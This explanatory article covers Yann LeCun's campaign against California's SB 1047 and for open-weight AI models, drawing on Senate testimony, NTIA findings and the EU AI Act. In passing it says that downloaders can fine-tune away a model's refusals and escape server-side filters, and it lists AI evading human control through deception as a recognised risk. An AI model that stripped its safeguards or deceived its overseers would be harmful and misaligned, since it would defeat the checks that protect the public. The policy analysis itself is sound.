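# Yann LeCun's campaign against California's SB 1047 and for open-weight models

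## Who Yann LeCun is and what the dispute over open models is about

Yann LeCun is a French-American computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which underlies most of today's AI. Since 2023 he has argued that governments should regulate the uses of AI and leave companies and researchers free to build and publish models. In 2024 he used that argument to oppose SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models. LeCun earned his doctorate in Paris in 1987, spent a year in Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto, and then joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey. There he developed the convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters across an image and adjusts them during training. Banks were early users. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) described a cheque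 reader, already in commercial service, that processed several million cheques a day.

LeCun became a professor at New York University in 2003. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013, according to Meta's biographical page *Yann LeCun*. He led the company's AI research and served as its chief AI scientist until he left in 2025. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The citation, reprinted in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), credits the three with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". They had known one another since the 1980s, and all three kept working on neural networks through years when much of the field doubted them. In Facebook's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019), LeCun recalled noticing Bengio, then a master's student, asking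 sharp questions at a talk in Montreal, and later hiring him at Bell Labs. The three now disagree about the dangers of AI. Hinton and Bengio came to believe that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, while LeCun thinks such fears are badly overblown. Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts.

### Weights and what a downloader can do with them

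The dispute over open models is about weights. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. Anyone who has the weights and the modest amount of code needed to run them has the model.

Many developers keep the weights on their own servers. Customers reach the model through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send inputs and receive outputs. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT work this way. The developer can watch for misuse, close an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one whose weights anyone may download and run.

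The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, has described what users can do with a downloaded model. They can run it on their own machines or on rented ones, so a hospital or a bank need not send confidential data to the developer. They can also change it, most importantly by fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of new examples, such as text in a language that the original data lacked. Without new data, they can store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, remove some of the parameters, or merge several models into one. All of this usually takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch.

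Fine-tuning works just as well for harmful purposes. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon, but that tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, so a downloader can train it away and share the altered model. Filters that a company runs on its own servers are even easier to avoid, because the downloader runs the model without them. Closed models are vulnerable too, since users find prompts that get around the safeguards, and some companies sell fine-tuning through their APIs. Still, the NTIA judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. Researchers are trying to build models that resist harmful fine-tuning. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst a model might do after realistic tampering, so testing the model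 as released can miss the danger.

LeCun usually speaks of "open-source AI" when he means open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply what a skilled person would need to build a substantially equivalent system: the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and a detailed account of the training data, including data that the developer cannot share. A model released as weights alone, or under a licence that forbids certain uses, does not meet this definition. Outsiders can still alter such a model, but they cannot fully check how it was made. This matters for LeCun's case because some benefits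 of open-source software, above all that kind of inspection, carry over only in part.

### The property on which both sides build

Anyone can study and adapt a model's weights once they are released, and nobody can recall them. A platform such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can keep sharing it. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a system in which users pass files directly to one another, so there is no central copy to take down. Authorities have some control over the largest models because these tend to run in commercial data centres, whose owners can be given legal orders, but they have no similar way to control a model that fits on a desktop machine.

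LeCun and his opponents draw opposite conclusions from these facts. LeCun argues that open weights give the public access to knowledge that a few companies would otherwise control, so the developer's loss of control is a large part of the reason to release them. The broadcaster NDTV reported that he was still making this argument in November 2026. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that once a developer releases a model in this way, "It's entirely out of your hands." He added that the open models of that time posed relatively limited risks, but he worried about where they were heading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* partly supports both sides, stating that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, while others might hold back science or concentrate a great deal of power if their weights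 stayed closed.

The same document puts the best open models several months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will probably be available for download within a year, and anyone who hopes to prepare defences has roughly that long.

Whether a particular release is a mistake depends on what it is compared with. The NTIA recommended looking at marginal risk, meaning the harm that open weights add beyond what people could already do with closed models, other technology such as search engines, and weights already in circulation. If a search engine yields the same recipe for a poison as easily, the release adds little risk. Meta, Microsoft and many civil-society groups endorsed some version of this test. The agency itself pointed out a weakness in the test. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that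 would justify holding back a model may arrive only after its release, when it is too late to do so. The agency also warned against concluding that an unsafe release is wise so long as equally unsafe models exist.

### The model layer and the application layer

LeCun's proposal depends on a distinction between the model layer and the application layer, two places where a government can act. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a general language model. A second company downloads them, fine-tunes the model on clinical records and sells hospitals a tool that suggests diagnoses. The general model belongs to the model layer and the diagnostic tool to the application layer. The second company can keep its tool closed even though the general model's weights are public.

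A rule at the application layer would fall on the seller of the diagnostic tool. Regulators could require the seller to show that the tool is accurate for the patients and illnesses doctors will use it for. A rule at the model layer would fall on the company that developed the model. That company might have to test the model for dangerous abilities before release, or report on its precautions, regardless of what anyone later built with it. LeCun wants rules at the application layer and objects to rules at the model layer.

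This view has considerable merit. An advertising company and an unrelated hospital can use the same language model, one to draft advertisements and the other to read X-ray reports, but only the hospital's use puts patients' lives at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that risks come from a model's interactions with people, institutions and other technology as well as from the model in isolation.

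Regulating products does not reach someone who downloads a model's weights, removes the refusals and uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, because that person has no product for a regulator to inspect. Criminal law applies, but only if the police can find the person, and usually after the damage is done. Those who favour rules on the models themselves have this case in mind, and they disagree with LeCun largely about how likely and how serious it is. Some protection is possible without regulating either models or products. Firms that make DNA to order can screen the sequences that customers request, and hospitals can keep backups offline. However, the evidence that such measures work against AI-related harm is sparse, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

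### Negligence, strict liability and the duty of care

Besides regulating developers, the law can hold them liable, which means they must pay for harm. Much of the argument over the California bill was about which kind of liability developers would face.

The ordinary rule in American injury law is negligence. The person suing must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care not to injure others, that the defendant failed to take that care, that this failure caused the harm, and that real damage followed. A driver who was sober, attentive and within the speed limit therefore does not normally pay for an accident that no reasonable driver would have avoided.

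The American judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula in a case of 1947 about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Take a safety test that costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $500 million. If the chance of that loss is one in a thousand, P × L is $500,000, and a developer may reasonably skip the test. At one in a hundred the product is $5 million, and skipping it is negligent. Courts rarely do the sum, and for a new kind of model nobody knows P with any confidence. Still, the formula shows why the standard is flexible: what counts as reasonable care rises with the danger.

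Under strict liability, the defendant pays no matter how careful it was. American law applies this rule mostly to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to defective products. If a bottle explodes in a customer's hand because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer can be liable even if its inspections were excellent.

The difference between strict liability and negligence is large for a developer who gives weights away. Under strict liability for all harm done with its model, a developer would have to pay damages when a stranger removed the safeguards and committed a crime, no matter how well it had tested the model. It would bear that risk for every download while earning nothing from most of them, and might well stop publishing. Under negligence, it could defend itself by arguing that it took reasonable care. The stranger's crime may also break the chain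 of causation between the developer's conduct and the harm, but courts are less willing to accept this when the crime was foreseeable. People are widely known to strip safeguards from open models, so a developer could not count on that argument. Because it can do so little after release, the developer would have to take most of the care a court might expect before publishing the weights.

Negligence law already applies to AI companies without a special statute, but it is much less certain how courts would treat a model that someone else has altered. A legislature can also write a duty of care into a statute and let a public official enforce it.

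### Measuring the scale of a model

A law that covers only the largest models needs a measure of size that is available before anyone knows what a model can do. Several governments have used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training. The unit is the FLOP, one such operation. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (for this purpose, the weights) and D the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words in the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explained where the 6 comes from. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the co-authors. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then requires a second pass, backwards through the network,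 to work out how each weight should change, and this costs about twice as much, or 4N. Together they come to 6N operations for every token.

In this estimate, Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that turn words into numbers at the model's input, whereas the Chinchilla study of 2022 counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes. They also left out the computation that relates each token to the others in the passage, which is small unless the passage is very long. Neither omission matters much for a large model trained on passages of ordinary length.

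By the formula, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. To reach SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, its developer would need about 42 trillion tokens, or a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters trained on the same text. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens takes only 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, 1/15,000 of the compute for the original run.

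Compute measures how much calculation went into a model, and it measures danger only indirectly. A developer with better data or methods can get more ability out of the same number of operations, so the ability of models at a fixed threshold changes from year to year. More models also pass the threshold as computing power grows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates that the first model in its records to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Based on the trend at the time of that estimate, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

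## 2023: Llama and the argument for regulating applications

LeCun's campaign began with models far smaller than those SB 1047 was written to cover. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Meta trained the largest on about 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula above, less than a hundredth of the bill's threshold.

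In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta called the release public and tied it to the company's commitment to open science. It argued that smaller, capable models would let researchers without much computing equipment study how such systems work. Meta (2023) made the code available to anyone but licensed the weights for noncommercial research, and decided case by case which applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories would receive them.

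Meta kept control of the weights for only a few days. They appeared on the message board 4chan and on BitTorrent, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*, and anyone could then download them. A developer that sends a file to many laboratories relies on all of them to keep it safe, and one leak has much the same effect as publication.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

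The leak brought the first political challenge. On 6 June 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley (2023), the Democrat and the Republican who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They accepted much of the case for openness, agreeing that outside researchers could find and fix faults in an open model and that open models might keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they complained that Meta had released LLaMA with minimal protection when it should have known that the weights would spread.

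The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and what it had done to assess the risk of a leak. They also asked whether it had considered offering access through an API, and whether it had a rule for deciding when a model was too capable to release. They noted that Meta spoke of a leak even though its chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

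Some of their evidence was weak. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a son in trouble who needs money, while LLaMA wrote it. But ChatGPT was a finished product that OpenAI had trained to refuse such requests, whereas LLaMA was a base model meant for research. The example also shows little marginal risk, because a swindler can write that note without help. Their stronger point was that a company that runs its own model can correct it once abuse appears, while a released model "will always be available to bad actors". VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science, and that advocates of open-source AI saw the letter as a threat.

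Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta went further and released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, to anyone who accepted its licence. Most businesses could use it for free. Companies whose services had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and nobody could use the model's outputs to improve a different language model. The licence was permissive, but because of these restrictions Llama 2 did not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

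LeCun described Meta's precautions when Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether any developer could judge if a release was wise (U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2024). He said Meta had vetted the people who downloaded the first LLaMA, but he did not mention that the model had leaked. He added that open language models had been available for three years without the feared harm. For Llama 2, he said, Meta had removed the most toxic material from the training data, and a group separate from the builders had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model, or attacking it to find its faults. Meta also gave the model to friendly hackers at the DEF CON conference, fine-tuned away the faults that testers found, and offered rewards for reports of others.

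This was serious testing, and more than the senators had found in the papers for the first LLaMA. But DEF CON met in August, after the release, so its findings could improve only later copies, and anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep the uncorrected copy.

### What LeCun told the Intelligence Committee

LeCun gave that answer on 19 September 2023, at a hearing on AI and national security. He appeared with two political scientists, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. His written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), is milder than his reputation. In it he named safety and access as the two defining issues and offered the open sharing of current technology as a way to start on both. He granted that not every model can or should be open.

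In the statement, LeCun also did not ask Congress to limit regulation to applications. He welcomed work with regulators on "transparency requirements, red teaming standards, and safety mitigations". He also praised the voluntary commitments that Meta and other companies had made to the White House that summer, which included testing AI systems before release. Both sets of measures apply to the models themselves. LeCun was testifying as a Meta executive, so the statement may reflect what the company was ready to accept as much as his own opinion.

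He took a harder line in his answers and posts. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether he wanted a law to require openness, LeCun said it should be neither mandated nor "regulated out of existence". The Decoder reported that in a post that autumn he favoured regulating products but objected to regulating research and development. He wrote that calling for the latter implies that the people and organisations doing the work are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil.

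### The argument in six steps

LeCun did not number his premises. Put together from the testimony, the answers and the posts, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Current models are far from human-level intelligence.** They write fluently but reason poorly. A child quickly learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, and no robot can do the same. LeCun told the committee that language models cannot plan: they retrieve plans from their training data and adapt them.

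2. **General research does no harm until someone applies it.** In an answer that Hendrix (2023) recorded in *Transcript*, LeCun called the models released so far basic infrastructure, not particularly useful until somebody customises them for a task. NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate* summarises him as arguing for the free exchange of ideas, papers, code and trained models, so he counted weights among the ordinary results of research.

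3. **Governments can regulate products by their use.** Asked whether the public should simply trust the companies, LeCun answered that this is why regulation exists. His examples were driver assistance in cars and software that reads medical images.

4. **Open platforms are safer, because many people inspect them.** Much of the internet runs on open-source software such as Linux and Apache. LeCun expected a community of outside developers to find and repair the weaknesses of an open model in the same way, and he said that Meta was getting such reports constantly for Llama 2.

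5. **AI assistants will mediate what people read, so a few firms must not control them.** In a decade or two, LeCun told Ossoff, everyone's dealings with the digital world will pass through an assistant that in effect holds all human knowledge. "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous." The assistants must know every language and culture, and he thought that only contributions from a very wide population, as with Wikipedia, could achieve this.

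6. **Therefore rules on research and release do more harm than good.**

The conclusion depends on weighing the benefits of rules on release against their drawbacks. The first three premises are meant to show that such rules would prevent little harm, and the next two that their drawbacks would be large.

The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3 together. If a model harms nobody until someone applies it, and the law can reach every dangerous application, then a rule on release adds only delay. Premise 2 is true in a narrow sense, since weights on a disk do nothing. But a master key also does nothing until someone uses it, and a locksmith who publishes one still makes burglary easier. The important question is whether release enables harmful uses that the law cannot stop in time, and the answer depends on premise 3.

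LeCun's examples suit product regulation well. Regulators can locate a carmaker and test its cars before anyone buys them. Senator John Cornyn raised LeCun's view with Ding, asking why the government should regulate AI when it already regulates the sectors that use it. Ding agreed that rules by sector were a good start and cited the draft EU law as a model. But he put large language models in a "murky area", because the safety risks of a general text generator are hard to compare with those of a chemical plant, for example. Ding and Jensen also wanted more outside scrutiny than LeCun had proposed in his answer. Ding suggested letting independent researchers study a model at several stages of its training, and Jensen compared the task to the work of the Food and Drug Administration, which inspects medicines before they go on sale.

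Product rules leave a gap for criminals, but the argument can still hold if models are too weak to help them much, which premise 1 is meant to establish. The lack of human-level intelligence is poor evidence for this, however. LeCun himself told Cornyn that machines could already reach superhuman performance at relatively narrow tasks, and a system that finds software flaws faster than any person can be dangerous even if it cannot load a dishwasher. The argument needs the marginal risk to be low, and because that risk depends on particular abilities, showing that it is low requires testing them.

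Premise 1 is also a statement about the models of 2023. LeCun was writing about the technology as it existed then, and he recommended opening current tools. He expected that systems able to plan in the real world would probably appear over the following decade, and he said they would be more controllable than language models because their designers could build in goals and limits. If such systems arrive sooner, or are built from language models after all, the case for release has to be made again.

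Linux is a weaker precedent than it looks, because a model's weights are billions of numbers and nobody can find and correct a fault by reading them, as a programmer can with code. Outsiders have to probe the model's behaviour or study its inner workings by experiment. Having the weights helps with that, and even sceptics on the committee saw the value. Its chairman, Mark Warner, noted how quickly users had got past ChatGPT's safeguards and thought this was a reason for openness, since more friendly hackers could test an open model. Even if premise 4 were false and inspection did not improve safety at all, rules on release would still do more harm than good if they prevented little misuse and kept small companies and universities from useful tools.

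Much the same is true of premise 5. Even if the prediction about assistants proves wrong, or many competing closed firms serve the public well enough, the first three premises would still count against strict rules. But premise 5 cannot support LeCun's conclusion by itself. His conclusion covers rules on release in general, and the premise counts only against rules that prevent the release of models good enough to build assistants on. A duty to test a model first, and to publish it if it passes, would still allow an open platform.

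### The charge of regulatory capture

In late October LeCun added an accusation about motives, which arose from an exchange on X with Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI. On 29 October, days before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, Tegmark thanked Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen for taking those dangers seriously. He wrote in the post, which DailyAI reproduced, that arguments from Turing, Hinton, Bengio and others "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone".

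LeCun answered the charge of lobbying by accusing Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of massive corporate lobbying and attempted regulatory capture (seeking rules that hold back their competitors), according to a copy of his reply in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*. Futurism and Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) give the same three names. In the same post, LeCun told Tegmark that he, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research and development. If those people succeeded, LeCun wrote, the result would be a catastrophe in which "a small number of companies will control AI".

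The worry has some basis. VentureBeat noted that Altman had told a Senate subcommittee in May that he agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI. A large firm can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over many customers, which a new firm cannot do. But a company can also gain from a justified rule, as airlines with good maintenance gain from safety inspections. If LeCun's charge is true, it is a reason to be suspicious of the companies' proposals, but their models could still be dangerous. Critics could also be suspicious of Meta, which had its own commercial reasons for giving models away.

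At the May hearing, Altman had proposed requiring licences only above a certain level of capability, so that small companies and open-source projects could carry on without them, which in effect answered part of LeCun's charge before he made it. The exemption would protect a start-up with a modest model but not an open release at the frontier, which Meta was working towards, so it meets the complaint of small developers better than LeCun's own. Within days of LeCun's post, Hassabis said in an interview that he disagreed with most of it, and he counted access to powerful systems by people who would misuse them among the risks that needed attention.

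The charge fits the scientists badly. Hinton had left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio led an academic institute in Montreal. LeCun claimed that very few academics believed in the doomsday scenarios and described Tegmark, Bengio, Hinton and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as vocal exceptions. But that May hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton and Bengio, had signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The signatures show that more than a handful of academics were worried, though not what most researchers thought, and LeCun offered no figures on that either.

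### Irreversibility, and the race between attack and defence

The most direct reply to LeCun in 2023 was that nobody can recall a released model or stop others from removing its safeguards. Blumenthal and Hawley had made the first point in June, and Amodei warned about it at their subcommittee's hearing on 25 July, where Bengio and Russell also testified. Bengio wanted governments to limit who could access powerful systems and to oversee those who did. Hinton likewise thought that opening powerful models would let more people do dangerous things with them.

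Release is irreversible, so evidence gathered afterward comes too late to stop it, as the NTIA pointed out. That alone does not make release wrong, since publishing a scientific paper is irreversible too. LeCun relied on this kind of evidence when he answered Heinrich by citing three harmless years. That record is evidence about the models of those years, and it counts against anyone who predicted they would soon cause disaster. It is much weaker evidence about more capable successors, since the older models may have been harmless only because they were weak.

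LeCun also told Warner that defenders would win because good people considerably outnumber bad people and have better education and more resources. He therefore saw AI as the countermeasure against attacks that use AI, and pointed to social networks, where AI had greatly improved the removal of terrorist propaganda and other forbidden material over five years.

The example is a good one for what it covers. But Meta owns the network that it defends. It can scan posts as they arrive, and when a filter misses something it can change the filter for everyone at once. A hospital with old computers has no such position, and neither does a city facing a new pathogen. Numbers also count for less than LeCun supposed when one success is enough. Suppose that 1,000 people try independently to use a model for a catastrophic attack, each with a chance p of succeeding. The probability that at least one succeeds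 is

1 − (1 − p)^1000

If 1,000 attackers each have a 0.001 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. If defenders halve each attacker's chance, the overall chance falls only to about 39 per cent. These figures are invented, and real attempts would hardly be independent. For fraud or propaganda, where a single success does limited damage, LeCun's comparison of the numbers of attackers and defenders is a better guide.

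Warner said people had always been able to cheat in markets and lie in elections, but he worried that AI let them do so in almost unlimited volume. He also saw a military risk, because published weights help foreign governments as much as they help start-ups. LeCun had argued in his written statement that if the United States shared its models openly, it could improve them faster than adversaries could build on them. But he confirmed at the hearing that the Chinese company Alibaba was already offering Llama 2 on its cloud service outside China.

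Ding, whose research LeCun had praised for showing how quickly new technology spreads through the American economy, agreed with him that basic architecture should be open, but preferred an API for specific powerful models, as with ChatGPT. He told Warner that researchers could still experiment with the model, while the developer, and perhaps the government, could set rules for its use and shut out those who broke them. OpenAI already barred developers in China. An API does not let researchers examine the weights, and it lets the company decide who may use the model and for what. LeCun's main concern was to prevent a few firms from holding that power.

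## October 2023 to spring 2024: Bletchley, Washington and the EU AI Act

LeCun commented on European AI law before the first Llama model existed. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and that summer he told the news agency AFP that he generally favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", as The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021) reported. In a longer version of the interview, published by Energy Daily, he credited the Commission with good intentions but warned that Europe could fall behind if its rules were too restrictive. Yet the proposal dealt almost entirely with uses of AI. It would ban a few, such as social scoring by governments, and put duties on companies that sold AI for purposes such as hiring or policing. It included no rules for general-purpose models. LeCun's scepticism about a law that took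 roughly the approach he favoured suggests that he also cared about how heavy the rules were.

Two years later, governments turned their attention to the models themselves. Within six weeks in late 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Britain held an international summit on the technology's dangers, and EU negotiators agreed on the main terms of the AI Act.

### Bletchley Park and the Mozilla statement

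In October, shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park, LeCun told the Financial Times that "regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive," according to a repost of the article by Today in the Markets. He said the demand for such rules came from the "superiority complex" of leading companies that believed only they could be trusted to develop AI safely. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's AI optimism is overblown* reported that, in the same interview, he called it preposterous to think that today's AI could wipe out humanity. That claim was easy to defend but largely failed to address the concerns of Hinton and Bengio, who were mainly worried about systems that did not exist yet.

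The summit opened on 1 November. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reported that 28 countries had signed a joint paper on AI. It also answered the charge of regulatory capture by pointing out that even challengers to the largest companies were asking governments to step in. Governments at the summit also backed government involvement in testing new models. Press Herald reported that Rishi Sunak said companies should not be left to mark their own homework, and that Hassabis and Amodei supported the plan. Such tests examine a model before anyone applies it, so the agreement was a step towards rules at the model layer, although it was voluntary and did not forbid open release.

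A Politico newsletter of 3 November, reproduced by OpenUK (2023), divided the debate into two camps. OpenAI and Anthropic leaned towards closed models, while Meta, Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI built open ones. The open side also had support beyond these developers. Around 31 October, on the eve of the summit, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which LeCun signed. The statement's web page is undated. It lists 82 signatories by name and gives a total of 1,821 signatures.

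The signatories conceded that people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but said the same is true of closed models and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They warned that governments can concentrate power and hurt competition by rushing into the wrong kind of regulation. They called openness "an antidote, not a poison" and wanted it to support public scrutiny, easier entry for new companies and independent research into risks.

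LeCun and Joelle Pineau signed for Meta. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, signed with two colleagues, as did Jean-Noël Barrot, the French minister for digital affairs. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, who had exposed errors in commercial face-analysis software, also signed, as did the security expert Bruce Schneier, though none of the three had an obvious stake in Meta's success. The signatories said they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models.

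They could agree partly because the statement was mild. It did not call for exempting open models from regulation, and one of its aims was to help regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems. The signatories rejected the idea that tight, proprietary control is the only way to protect society, but few people held that view. Even Altman's licensing proposal of May would have exempted smaller open projects. Someone could accept every sentence of the statement and still think that a model able to help design a weapon should stay closed.

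### Biden's order and the NTIA's answer

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it two days later as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 operations until officials set a better one, and SB 1047 later used the same figure. The order did not restrict open weights, but in section 4.6 Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about them and report on their risks, their benefits and the right policy.

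The consultation covered "dual-use foundation models". NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) reproduces the definition from the order. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data and is useful in many contexts. It also performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or a user could easily modify it to do so. The order gave three examples:

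- making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

Within days of the order, and without waiting for the consultation, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden a letter of protest. McNamara (2023), an engineer who said he had signed it, wrote in *Open Source AI* that the order's broad definitions threatened open-source development. Press Herald named Mensch, Amjad Masad of the software company Replit and Tobi Lütke of Shopify as signatories but gave no full list, so it is unclear from its report whether LeCun signed.

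Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the case at greater length for a Senate forum on 6 December, the day after Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023) repeated LeCun's points about outside inspection and regulatory capture, and added that universities depend on open models because they cannot afford to train their own. Casado also feared losing ground to China. He answered the objection that nobody can explain how a model reaches its outputs by saying that recent advances had "now solved this problem". This was wrong, because researchers could trace some simple behaviours inside small models but could not check a large one for faults this way. Casado's comparison with open-source software therefore had the same weakness as LeCun's appeal to Linux.

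The NTIA asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. In March, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, organised a joint letter urging the White House and Congress to use great caution in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024). That month, LeCun called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). His comparison was uneven, because it weighed the risk from the open models of the time against the risk from closed assistants that did not exist yet.

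On 30 July 2024 the agency published its answer. NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor the risks of open models but not to restrict the weights of systems then available. The agency thought the evidence too thin to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended a cycle of three steps:

1. **Collect evidence.** The government should support research, encourage safety standards and, where appropriate, compel developers to submit to audits and disclose information.

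2. **Evaluate it.** Officials should choose specific risks, set measurable warning signs for each and fix the level at which they would consider acting.

3. **Act if necessary.** Once the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits, the government could restrict access to a model or take other measures, such as controlling the materials needed for a weapon.

The agency's most useful idea was what it called the policymaking runway, the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. By testing the best closed models, officials can learn what open models will probably be able to do next and decide on restrictions before anyone releases the weights. The method fails if an open model gains a dangerous ability first, or if the gap becomes too short for a government to act.

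The agency also found a flaw in the order's definition. Meta's Llama 3 8B had too few parameters, at 8 billion, to count as a dual-use foundation model, but it beat Llama 2 70B, which had enough, on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. A fixed size threshold can therefore miss capable models. The agency still thought such thresholds could serve as a first filter for deciding which models to examine.

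For the models of 2024, LeCun and the NTIA reached the same practical conclusion. The agency also agreed with him that many risks are best reduced downstream of the weights, for example with better filters for fraudulent email. But LeCun opposed rules on research and release on principle, whereas the NTIA advised waiting because it lacked evidence, and it wanted the power to compel audits in the meantime. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. That order had prompted the agency's plan.

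### How the EU AI Act treats open models

The European Union went further than Washington by writing duties for model developers into law. The final AI Act keeps the rules for high-risk uses that the Commission proposed in 2021 and adds separate rules for providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the European market.

Every such provider must write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with European copyright law, and publish a summary of the material used in training. The duty to inform other companies matters most for small start-ups, which must meet the Act's rules for their own products but have little power to demand information from a large supplier.

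Article 53(2) exempts some open models from the first two of these duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption makes sense because companies can examine such a model for themselves. The other two duties remain because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright.

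The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the compliance guide *GPAI models*. That is one tenth of the threshold in Biden's order and SB 1047. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can place a model below the threshold in the same class if it is capable enough. The provider then has further duties, listed in the law firm Hogan Lovells' chart *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The provider must test the model, including by red-teaming, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft or tampering.

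| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Qualifying open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

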